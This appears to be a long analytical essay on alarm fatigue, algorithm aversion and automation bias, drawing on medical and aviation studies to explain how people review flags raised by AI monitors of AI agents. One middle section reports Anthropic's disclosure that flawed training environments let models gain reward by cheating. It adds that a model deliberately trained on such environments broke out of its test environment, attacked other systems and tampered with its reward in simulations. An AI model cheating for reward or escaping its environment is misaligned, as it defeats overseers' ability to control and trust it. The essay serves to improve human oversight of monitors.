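Between January 2009 and June 2012, the Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events, 80 of them fatal. A US Food and Drug Administration database contained reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. Neither figure isolates deaths from the cry-wolf effect. The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but 30 of its 98 events involved an absent or inadequate alarm system, and in 25 the alarm was not audible everywhere it needed to be. Reporting was mostly voluntary, so the true totals are probably higher.

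According to *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), recent reviews still find that as many as 94% of intensive-care alarms need no action.

Many of these alarms are accurate. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* (2023) separates false alarms, where the measurement is wrong, from non-actionable ones, where the measurement is right but the patient needs no response. AI monitors can produce both kinds. A monitor may misread a harmless command as a deletion, or correctly report a deletion that the user had requested. The monitor would have to read commands more accurately to avoid the first kind, and would need more information about what the agent was allowed to do to avoid the second.

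Prescription warnings are a closer parallel to flag review than bedside alarms are, because the doctor reads a message, can consult the patient's record and makes a decision that others can examine later. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of such alerts on average. Researchers who later assessed the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

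Those ranges are too wide to give a typical rate of wrongful dismissal, partly because the studies covered different kinds of alert. Overrides were appropriate 63% to 100% of the time for drug-allergy alerts and 0% to 95% of the time for drug-interaction alerts. In one intensive-care study in the review, the overrides judged inappropriate were more dangerous, with 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100, compared with 2.7 per 100 for those judged appropriate.

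Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, show that a good overall record can hide frequent dismissal of correct alerts. They examined 382 prescription alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul, drawn from 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse used the medical records to judge whether each alert and the response to it were appropriate.

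| | Doctor overrode it | Doctor followed it | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alert (28) | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Wrong alert (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors responded appropriately in 353 of the 382 cases (92%), but they overrode more than half of the correct alerts. Overriding every alert without reading it would have been appropriate in 354 cases.

Park and colleagues suggest that a habit formed by so many wrong alerts may explain some of the wrongful overrides. Their data can't establish this, because the system didn't prompt doctors for their reasons for overriding alerts. An unclear message could have had the same effect.

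### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found the usual pattern in a simulated flying task, with student pilots complying less with traffic alerts as more of them were false. Professional air traffic controllers behaved differently in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), which studied radar records around 497 conflict alerts from five facilities. Conflict alerts warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close together, and 47% of the 497 were false.

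Wickens and colleagues found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more cases in which aircraft actually came too close. We would expect more missed or late responses at those facilities if false alerts had led controllers to ignore true ones.

Their explanation is that controllers watched the traffic themselves and often acted before the alert sounded. Controllers could also check an alert against the radar display, which fits what Manzey and colleagues later found in the laboratory. Of the alerts, 53% were true, which is fairly reliable by the standards of flag review and well above the 39% at which Getty's participants still responded quickly. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

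Flag reviewers have only part of this advantage. They can check a flag, but they usually can't anticipate it, because they don't know about the case until the flag arrives. A team whose flags are nearly all false can therefore take little reassurance from the controllers' record.

Research on these alerts also shows why a missing response can't be taken as neglect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007) examined several kinds of alert and found that controllers did not respond to most alerts and that many alerts were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route control were nuisances, based partly on whether and when controllers responded.

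This problem is worse when a review team estimates its monitor's precision from what reviewers dismiss. Every wrongful dismissal makes the monitor look less precise than it is, which seems to justify more dismissals. Wickens and colleagues avoided this feedback loop by using radar data to decide which alerts were true.

### The flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's disclosure of 31 August 2026 concerns its reinforcement learning environments, where it trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks. Some environments have flaws that let a model get the reward by cheating, and some can be solved only by cheating. Anthropic has found that these flaws contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

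Anthropic's monitoring had grown from a few classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and flaws were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them.

In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including cheating and broken tasks. It returned them to training runs only after they had been repaired and had passed a new certification.

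Even so, reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, which kept flawed environments in training, and the monitors missed other flawed environments altogether.

These dismissals could do considerable harm. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the dismissals, because a training run with a few wrongly dismissed environments is much milder than one built from 80 bad ones. But Anthropic suspects that imperfections in its quality control may have contributed to the incidents in which its models reached real computer systems.

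Anthropic did not disclose how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed, what share of all correct flags these were, or how long the environments stayed in training as a result. It also did not give the reviewers' reasons, explain how it discovered the mistakes, or say whether they came before or after the April freeze. Without a rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether reviewers dismissed correct flags rarely or routinely.

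It would also be premature to call this a cry-wolf effect. Reviewers had a heavy workload and the monitors evidently raised some false flags, conditions that favour such an effect. But reviewers may equally have read every flag carefully and failed to recognise the flaw, or applied a standard that made dismissal too easy.

Whatever the cause, habitually dismissing flags would have been much harder to justify here than in a search for rare sabotage. If 10% of environments were flawed, the hypothetical monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate would be right about 91% of the time it raised a flag. Anthropic hasn't published its monitors' actual rates, but with flaws this common, a reviewer should have good evidence before calling a flag false.

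Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and expects to work more with the staff who own the environments to make the monitors more precise. Stricter criteria should help if the old standard was too loose. But they will also make each dismissal take longer, and if the queue doesn't shrink, the extra work could encourage the kind of neglect that Manzey and colleagues saw under heavy load. More precise monitors would reduce that workload by raising fewer false flags, so the two changes make more sense together than stricter criteria would alone.

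### Telling justified dismissals from wrongful ones

A high dismissal rate is weak evidence that reviewers are dismissing correct flags, because most flags may be false. Even a rate that matches the share of false flags doesn't show that reviewers dismissed the right ones. Suppose 10 of 100 flags are correct and a reviewer dismisses 90. A careful reviewer might have escalated the ten correct flags, but a reviewer who chose ten at random would, on average, have escalated only one of them.

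Dismissal rates for each type of flag are more informative than a single overall rate. If past investigations show that password flags are correct much more often than file-deletion flags, a reviewer who dismisses both at the same rate is probably not responding to their content. The seriousness of the case should matter too. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Residents, who are still in training, overrode 64%, and faculty overrode 56%. Differences like these can help a team decide where to look first, but they don't show which group was right.

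The team also has to count dismissals that are logged as acceptances. The computer log in the Seoul hospital listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted. When Park and colleagues read the records, they found that at least 155 of those 182 were overrides, because the doctor had withdrawn the prescription and ordered the same thing again within 48 hours. At Anthropic, the equivalent would be withdrawing a flagged environment and later restoring it unchanged.

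Reading time can show that a reviewer dismissed a flag without checking it. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a check took about eight seconds, so anyone who decided faster could not have completed one. A team can estimate a similar minimum for each type of flag by timing how long it takes to open the transcript and find the relevant passage. It should separately record the delay before the reviewer opens the flag, since a long delay may only reflect a long queue. A quick dismissal can still be sound, for example when the flag duplicates one the reviewer has just investigated, and a long reading time doesn't prove that the reviewer checked, since they may have just left the window open.

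A reviewer's reason for dismissing a flag is useful if someone can verify it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that doctors in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. Poly and colleagues found that "will monitor" was among the most common reasons, but the studies didn't confirm that doctors then monitored the patient. A reviewer who dismisses a flag because the user approved the action should therefore link to the approval. If the same vague phrase appears under hundreds of dismissals, or the link leads to something irrelevant, the team has reason to reopen them.

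The best evidence on whether reviewers were right to dismiss flags comes from having someone else re-review a random sample of the dismissals. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined eight random overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often. They judged 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate, even in this group. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

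The error rate found in a re-review depends heavily on the denominator. In the Seoul study, 15 of 355 overrides (4%) were wrong because the alert was correct, but those 15 were 54% of all correct alerts. A team that reported only the first figure would conclude that its reviewers were doing well. To calculate the second, it also needs to know how many correct flags its reviewers escalated.

The sample must be large enough to find rare mistakes. If a second reader finds no wrongful dismissals among 50 chosen at random, the true share could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a share above 1% takes about 300 dismissals without a mistake. A team that can't review that many can sample the most serious types of flag more heavily, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate.

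The second reader should not see the first reviewer's decision, because it could sway them. The second reader may also be wrong. Researchers often measure agreement between judges with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Poly and colleagues report kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies they reviewed, but in the Seoul study kappa was only 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded appropriately. The panel there settled its differences by discussion. When agreement is that low, a team should clarify its criteria for dismissing flags before it counts disagreements as the first reviewer's mistakes.

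## Why people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err

Reviewers who have read hundreds of false flags have some reason to doubt the next one. But people may also stop relying on an algorithm after seeing only a few mistakes, even when it still does better than they do. The evidence comes from people who made forecasts or searched photographs, so it applies to reviewers of AI agents only by analogy.

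### Betting on a model or on oneself

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and predict how past applicants had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model also predicted these rankings from the same details.

Some participants first made 15 predictions and saw the true answer after each. A second group saw the model's 15 predictions and the answers, and a third did both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all of the next ten, and made ten predictions. Each prediction that counted earned them $1 if it came within five percentiles of the truth.

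The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Yet people who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's predictions. Seeing their own predictions miss, usually by more than the model's, didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on their own predictions.

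The same thing happened when people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, with errors nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when they chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own work can't be the whole explanation.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. In one airline experiment with 410 people, this difference could have been due to chance, but it was clear when Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,036.

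The effect can be modest. In the larger airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among these participants, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Most people who knew nothing about the model's record chose to use it, although the name "algorithm aversion" suggests a general dislike of algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found a preference for algorithms in several tasks. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then revised their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people.

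Logg and colleagues measured how far each participant moved from their first guess towards the advice. People moved 45% of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The figures were 37% and 21% for predicting songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for predicting whether one person would find another attractive. When 119 researchers were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, they expected participants to move further towards advice from people.

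In the weight experiment, participants relied too little on the advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. The advice was the average of 415 people's guesses, so it would have made sense to move most of the way towards it. Algorithm appreciation here meant discounting the advice less when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

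The two sets of findings are compatible because participants in the weight, song and attraction experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People are more likely to be averse to an algorithm when they have seen it err, when the alternative is their own judgement, or when they are experts. Aversion also depends on the subject. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's.

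Flag reviewers are usually specialists who compare the monitor's verdict with their own reading, and they regularly see its false flags. This makes them more like the people who abandoned algorithms than the lay people who guessed weights.

### Searching photographs for soldiers

The closest parallel to flag review is a task in which an automated detector reports whether it has found something hidden and a person makes the final decision. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, describes several such experiments. Students looked at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a military base, for three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a soldier, sometimes well camouflaged. A program called a contrast detector also reported whether it had found a soldier in each photograph.

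In one version, students answered before they saw the detector's answer. After the last photograph, some learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Everyone then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count towards a reward, which was 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who knew that the detector had done far better, 81% chose their own answers. In a related experiment, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

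Distrust was only one of the reasons students gave in their written explanations. In one experiment, 23% of participants said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others thought it fairer to earn a reward through their own work. Among students who knew that the detector had made about as many errors as they had, 71% gave the sensible reason that switching would earn them no more.

A reviewer might insist on their own judgement because they feel responsible for the decision. Better evidence of the monitor's accuracy wouldn't necessarily change that.

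The result reversed when students saw the detector's answer first. They then erred 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as a greater tendency to follow bad advice than to ignore good advice. Flag review is closer to this version, because reviewers open a case knowing the monitor has flagged it. The 81% figure also comes from a single choice about whose answers to reward, whereas reviewers decide case by case. It therefore probably overstates how often reviewers would reject a monitor that is better than they are.

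In three experiments published in 2002, with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues again used a visual detection task to compare reliance on automated aids with reliance on people. This is a fairly substantial body of work on one kind of task, but the students saw each photograph for less than a second and couldn't go back to study it, as a reviewer can with a transcript.

### Expecting a machine to be nearly perfect

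Before one of the soldier experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues told half the students that the detector would help them and the other half that a previous participant would. They told both groups that the help would be imperfect. The students expected the detector to make about 14 errors in 200 photographs (93% accuracy) and the person to make 46 (77%).

Participants in the larger airline experiment were also too optimistic about the model, which ranked only six of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen none of its predictions thought it would get 30 right, while those who had seen its predictions thought it would get about 15.

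Even an ordinary rate of error will disappoint people who expect a machine to be nearly perfect. In every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked, people thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. This doesn't support the idea that people turn to a human after seeing a machine err because they think only a human could be perfect. Instead, they seemed to learn more from the model's mistakes than from the human's larger ones.

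Some people keep using a machine after it fails. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant and could operate each part manually or automatically. One part failed periodically, but participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control of it during a session, even after a failure. Habit or the effort of switching may keep people using a machine they have begun to doubt.

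### Obvious errors and subtle ones

An obvious error is likely to reduce trust more than a subtle one does because it contradicts what people think machines do well. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with the model, participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, while they themselves were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a machine makes an obvious mistake, someone with these beliefs has reason to doubt its main strength and little reason to expect it to improve.

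Subtle errors are easier to excuse than obvious ones. A reviewer who could have made the same mistake may blame the difficulty of the case, or may not notice the error at all. This is an inference from what participants in the forecasting experiments believed, because the experiments didn't compare obvious errors with subtle ones.

An obvious error by a monitor may be weaker evidence about the rest of its work than the same error by a person. Judging colleagues by how easily they could have avoided a mistake works reasonably well, because someone who can't tell a test folder from a live database probably lacks other basic skills. But a language model might make that mistake because its prompt left out the folder's name, and still be good at finding hidden weaknesses in code.

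Developers also revise their monitors, so a mistake by an earlier version may be irrelevant to the current one. Reviewers who assume that machines can't improve could still trust the current version less because of that mistake.

### Letting people adjust the output

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to get people to use an imperfect model. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test. The participants all knew that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

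| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| First experiment (288 people) | |
| Use its forecasts unchanged | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second experiment (816 people) | |
| Use its forecasts unchanged | 47% |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
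| Move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

A small amount of control worked about as well as a large one. In the second experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts changed them by only about half to two-thirds of the permitted amount on average. They were also more accurate than people who couldn't make adjustments, because more of them used the model. This fits *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), which lists a desire for agency among the causes of aversion.

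In these two experiments, participants knew the model's average error but hadn't watched it make mistakes. In the third experiment, people got feedback between two rounds of forecasts, and those who had been able to adjust the model's output were more likely to choose an algorithm again. In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues also wrote that adjusting made people more tolerant of errors, but the abstract of the later version omits this.

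Reviewers can already discard the monitor's judgement entirely by dismissing a flag, so they have much more control than these participants, whose two-percentile adjustments left most of the model's judgement in place. A closer equivalent would be to let reviewers change a flag's severity rating by one step, and to require a second reader before anyone closes a serious case. This might make reviewers more willing to work with the monitor, but it would do harm if the team investigated only flags with the top rating, because lowering a flag by one step could then amount to dismissing it.

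### How flags differ from forecasts

Participants in the forecasting experiments saw the right answer soon after each practice prediction. Reviewers can prove some flags false within minutes but may never learn that they dismissed a correct one, so they see more of the monitor's mistakes than of their own. Even forecasters who saw that their own errors were larger tended to abandon the model, and reviewers have less evidence that could change their minds.

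Being able to read the transcript should help, because a reviewer who distrusts the monitor can still examine each flag and reach the right decision. The forecasters, by contrast, had to accept or reject all the model's official predictions at once. Distrust does most harm when it makes reviewers read less. Manzey and colleagues found that people in a simulated chemical plant kept checking even very unreliable alarms until their workload became too heavy.

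A flag is also an accusation against an AI agent, whereas a forecast of an exam result is only advice. Investigating the agent may interrupt a colleague's project or reflect badly on whoever gave it instructions. Reviewers may therefore want stronger evidence before acting on a flag than before accepting a forecast. But they might also take an allegation of sabotage more seriously because so much is at stake. The forecasting and soldier experiments can't show which tendency is stronger, because none of them involved an accusation.

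Reviewers would be wrong to demand proof of wrongdoing before escalating a flag. In the hypothetical pipeline, even flags whose transcripts looked fine exceeded the threshold for escalation. A reviewer who escalated only when misconduct seemed more likely than not would dismiss all of these flags, including about 1.4 of the 7.2 correct flags that get through the filter.

A team can test whether wording a flag as an accusation changes reviewers' decisions by giving two groups the same transcripts. One group would see actions flagged as sabotage, and the other would see the same actions flagged for checking. If the first group escalates fewer of the unsafe cases, the accusation is probably making reviewers require more proof.

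### After one embarrassing error

Suppose a monitor flags an agent's spelling correction as sabotage, and employees share a screenshot of the flag. The more flags the monitor has raised without such a blunder, the less this one should lower their opinion of it.

Suppose a good monitor averages one blunder per 1,000 flags and a poor monitor averages one per 100. Exactly one blunder in the first 100 flags is about four times as likely from the poor monitor as from the good one. Exactly one in the first 1,000 is more than 800 times as likely from the good monitor. The blunder looks the same in both cases, so people who remember it but don't know the number of flags can't tell which monitor they have. A team that discusses the blunder should also report the number of flags.

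An embarrassing miss should mainly change people's view of how well the monitor catches that kind of misconduct. Suppose a monitor has caught 90 of 100 planted cases, including four of the five that involved falsified research, and then misses a blatant falsification by a real agent. Adding the miss to the record lowers the overall hit rate from 90% to 89%, but lowers the rate for falsified research from 80% to 67%. These figures are rough, because five cases are very few and an incident noticed because the monitor missed it is not a random test. Still, the team has good reason to search harder for falsified research and hardly any new reason to worry about unrelated misconduct such as stealing passwords.

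The forecasting experiments suggest that after seeing a monitor err, reviewers will lose some, though probably not all, of their confidence in the monitor as a whole. Those who expected it to be almost perfect are likely to be the most disappointed. Reviewers who already know that most flags are false may not be troubled by another false one, but may lose confidence when the monitor misses something they would have caught at once.

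People may be most inclined to abandon an algorithm soon after seeing it err. In the dissertation *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), trust and perceived reliability were lower when an aid's errors were more recent. A team that surveys its reviewers the morning after a monitor errs may therefore overestimate the lasting loss of trust.

If the procedure requires reviewers to open every flag, they will probably keep doing so after the monitor errs, and any loss of trust will show up in how carefully they read. The team can compare reading times and escalations before and after the error, both for flags like the mistaken one and for other kinds. If reviewers start skimming password flags because the monitor wrongly flagged a spelling correction, they are overreacting. The comparison needs enough flags of each kind, since a few unusually easy cases could produce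 the same change.

The team will also want to explain what went wrong, but an explanation can reassure people more than it should. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) found that telling people why an aid might err increased their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted. Reviewers might be reassured to hear that the monitor's prompt had left out part of a file, even if nobody had corrected the prompt. The team should therefore rerun the monitor on the original case and similar ones, and give reviewers the results along with the explanation. If the mistake recurs, reviewers need to know which flags it affects.

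Showing reviewers how their own accuracy compares with the monitor's, using planted cases to measure both, may also help. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students were less likely to reject the better detector when they saw its superior results after each photograph, at the end of the session, or both. The researchers think people tend to overestimate their own ability, so reviewers shown only the monitor's accuracy would still have to guess their own.

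## Why people trust a silent monitor and follow a wrong flag

People show automation bias when they copy a machine's mistakes after seeing its answer on the screen. Even someone who would never bet on the machine may do this, as some students did when they searched photographs for soldiers.

The bias leads to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong prompt. A flag reviewer makes an omission error by missing an unsafe action because the monitor did not flag it, and a commission error by escalating a safe case only because the monitor flagged it. The experiments on both errors come from flight simulators, medicine and psychology laboratories. None involved reviewing an AI agent, so they apply to flag review only by analogy.

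### Complacency about automation that behaves consistently

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

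After about 20 minutes, people using automation that performed consistently were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose performance kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. High reliability may not be the whole cause, because some of the consistent automation was consistently poor. People may settle into a fixed amount of checking once they think they know how a machine behaves, while changes in its performance may prompt them to stay alert.

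When watching for malfunctions was people's only task, the complacency disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. A reviewer who spot-checks unflagged transcripts between urgent flags will therefore probably do worse than one who sets aside a morning for it. But in the hypothetical pipeline, only one unflagged transcript in 99,000 was unsafe. Either reviewer, checking 50 a week, would find one every 38 years on average, with nothing in between to remind them to keep looking.

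### What students missed when an aid was silent

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

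Of 100 events, the aid got 88 right, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers warned students that the aid could fail in either way and told them the map and gauges were always accurate.

| What the aid did | Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
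| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6 (no prompt to follow) |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved the total score because it was right much more often than it was wrong. At these error rates, it would have stopped helping if it had been right on fewer than about 80% of events, assuming students didn't become more careful as it got worse. But the total counts every event equally, so a team that judged its monitor this way could call it a success even if, among the cases the monitor failed to flag, reviewers missed more than a dozen times as many as they would have without it. If those cases were sabotage,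 the gain on other cases might not make up for the extra misses.

The students underestimated the aid. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but they guessed about 82% for each. In Lee and See's terms, they relied on the aid too much even though they trusted it too little. A reviewer who says that the monitor misses a lot may therefore still fail to look for what it misses.

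### Silences inside a flagged case

Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found a similar effect in breast screening, among mammogram readers who used a computer that marks suspicious areas. When the computer left a cancer unmarked, these readers missed it more often than readers who looked at the same images without the computer.

This is closer to flag review than the flight task is, because a monitor's flag also marks one part of a longer transcript. Suppose an agent deletes some files at the user's request and, 200 lines later, copies a password. If the monitor flags only the deletion, a reviewer may check it, find the user's request and dismiss the case without reaching the password. The reviewer would be right about the flag, but the transcript would be recorded as examined by both the monitor and a person. A summary of the most concerning actions could have the same effect if it left out the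 copied password.

But reviewers never open most unflagged transcripts. By the cost rule, leaving them unread is usually right, so it would be odd to call this a bias. Trusting the monitor's silence becomes an error when the reviewer can easily check the evidence, as in a transcript they already have open.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots had made similar errors in an experiment published in 1998, so the errors are not limited to students, who might be unusually easy to mislead. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, for example by falsely warning of an engine fire.

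According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers reminded the pilots before the flights that five other indicators could confirm a fire. When the warning appeared, nearly all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

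Some of the pilots also misremembered the flight. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that they recalled seeing several indicators that confirmed the fire, and cited them to justify the shutdown, though none had been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and thinks experience may encourage it by teaching pilots what they ought to see.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that in a 1998 experiment by Mosier's team, experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to omission errors, in which pilots miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. Pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. That is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable.

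The fire-warning result has no comparison with pilots who lacked the warning system, but an earlier experiment partly makes up for this. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots either an automated checklist or a traditional one. The automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots who used it shut that engine down, compared with a quarter of those with the traditional checklist. Since some pilots made the mistake even without automation, counting every wrong shutdown as automation bias would overstate the bias.

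### Wrong advice to doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

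| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop was about 60 percentage points for the inexperienced radiologists and 37 for the very experienced ones, but even the very experienced got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. If these percentages hold for the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of them right overall. They would have got 70% right by accepting every suggestion, but they fell short of that because they made mistakes on a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was correct.

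The drop of up to 60 percentage points overstates the harm from bad advice because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, and a right suggestion presumably lifts accuracy above what a radiologist would achieve alone. A comparison with people who get no advice measures the harm more directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes one such study, in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals to significantly below their baseline.

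Medical students made similar errors when prescribing. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, Lyell and colleagues (2017) had 120 final-year students use a simulated prescribing system, with or without automated warnings. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. The students who made errors had looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

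Other studies found smaller effects. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In 10% of cases, they prescribed drugs that the patient did not need. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of computerised clinical advice and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If doctors were wrong 20% of the time without advice, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

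The size of the effect evidently depends on the task. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the error rate rose to 30%, a sequence that seems likely to mislead. People might start with similar trust in a monitor if a company introduces it by demonstrating its best catches. None of this shows that such systems do harm on balance, and AI has improved results in some breast-screening trials.

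Unlike a cockpit light, a language model can also argue for its verdict in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Trials that only give doctors access to a model can't settle the question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. The doctors may have ignored good advice, followed bad advice, or done both. To find out, researchers would have to deliberately give some doctors wrong advice.

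### Explanations for automation bias

The explanation of commission errors with the most experimental support is that people save effort by not looking at contrary evidence. Skitka tested it against the idea that people look at this evidence but give it too little weight. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. The computer reported a fire in one engine, and the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story, which varied how reliable each source was and how far away the nearest airport was.

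Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, because students generally went with whichever source was more reliable. Similar experiments about a car and a nuclear power station gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Students who saw both pieces of evidence had no general preference for the computer, which suggests that those in the flight task followed wrong prompts because they had not checked the gauges. However, reading a story is much easier than steering with a joystick, and people in real work rarely know exactly how reliable each source is.

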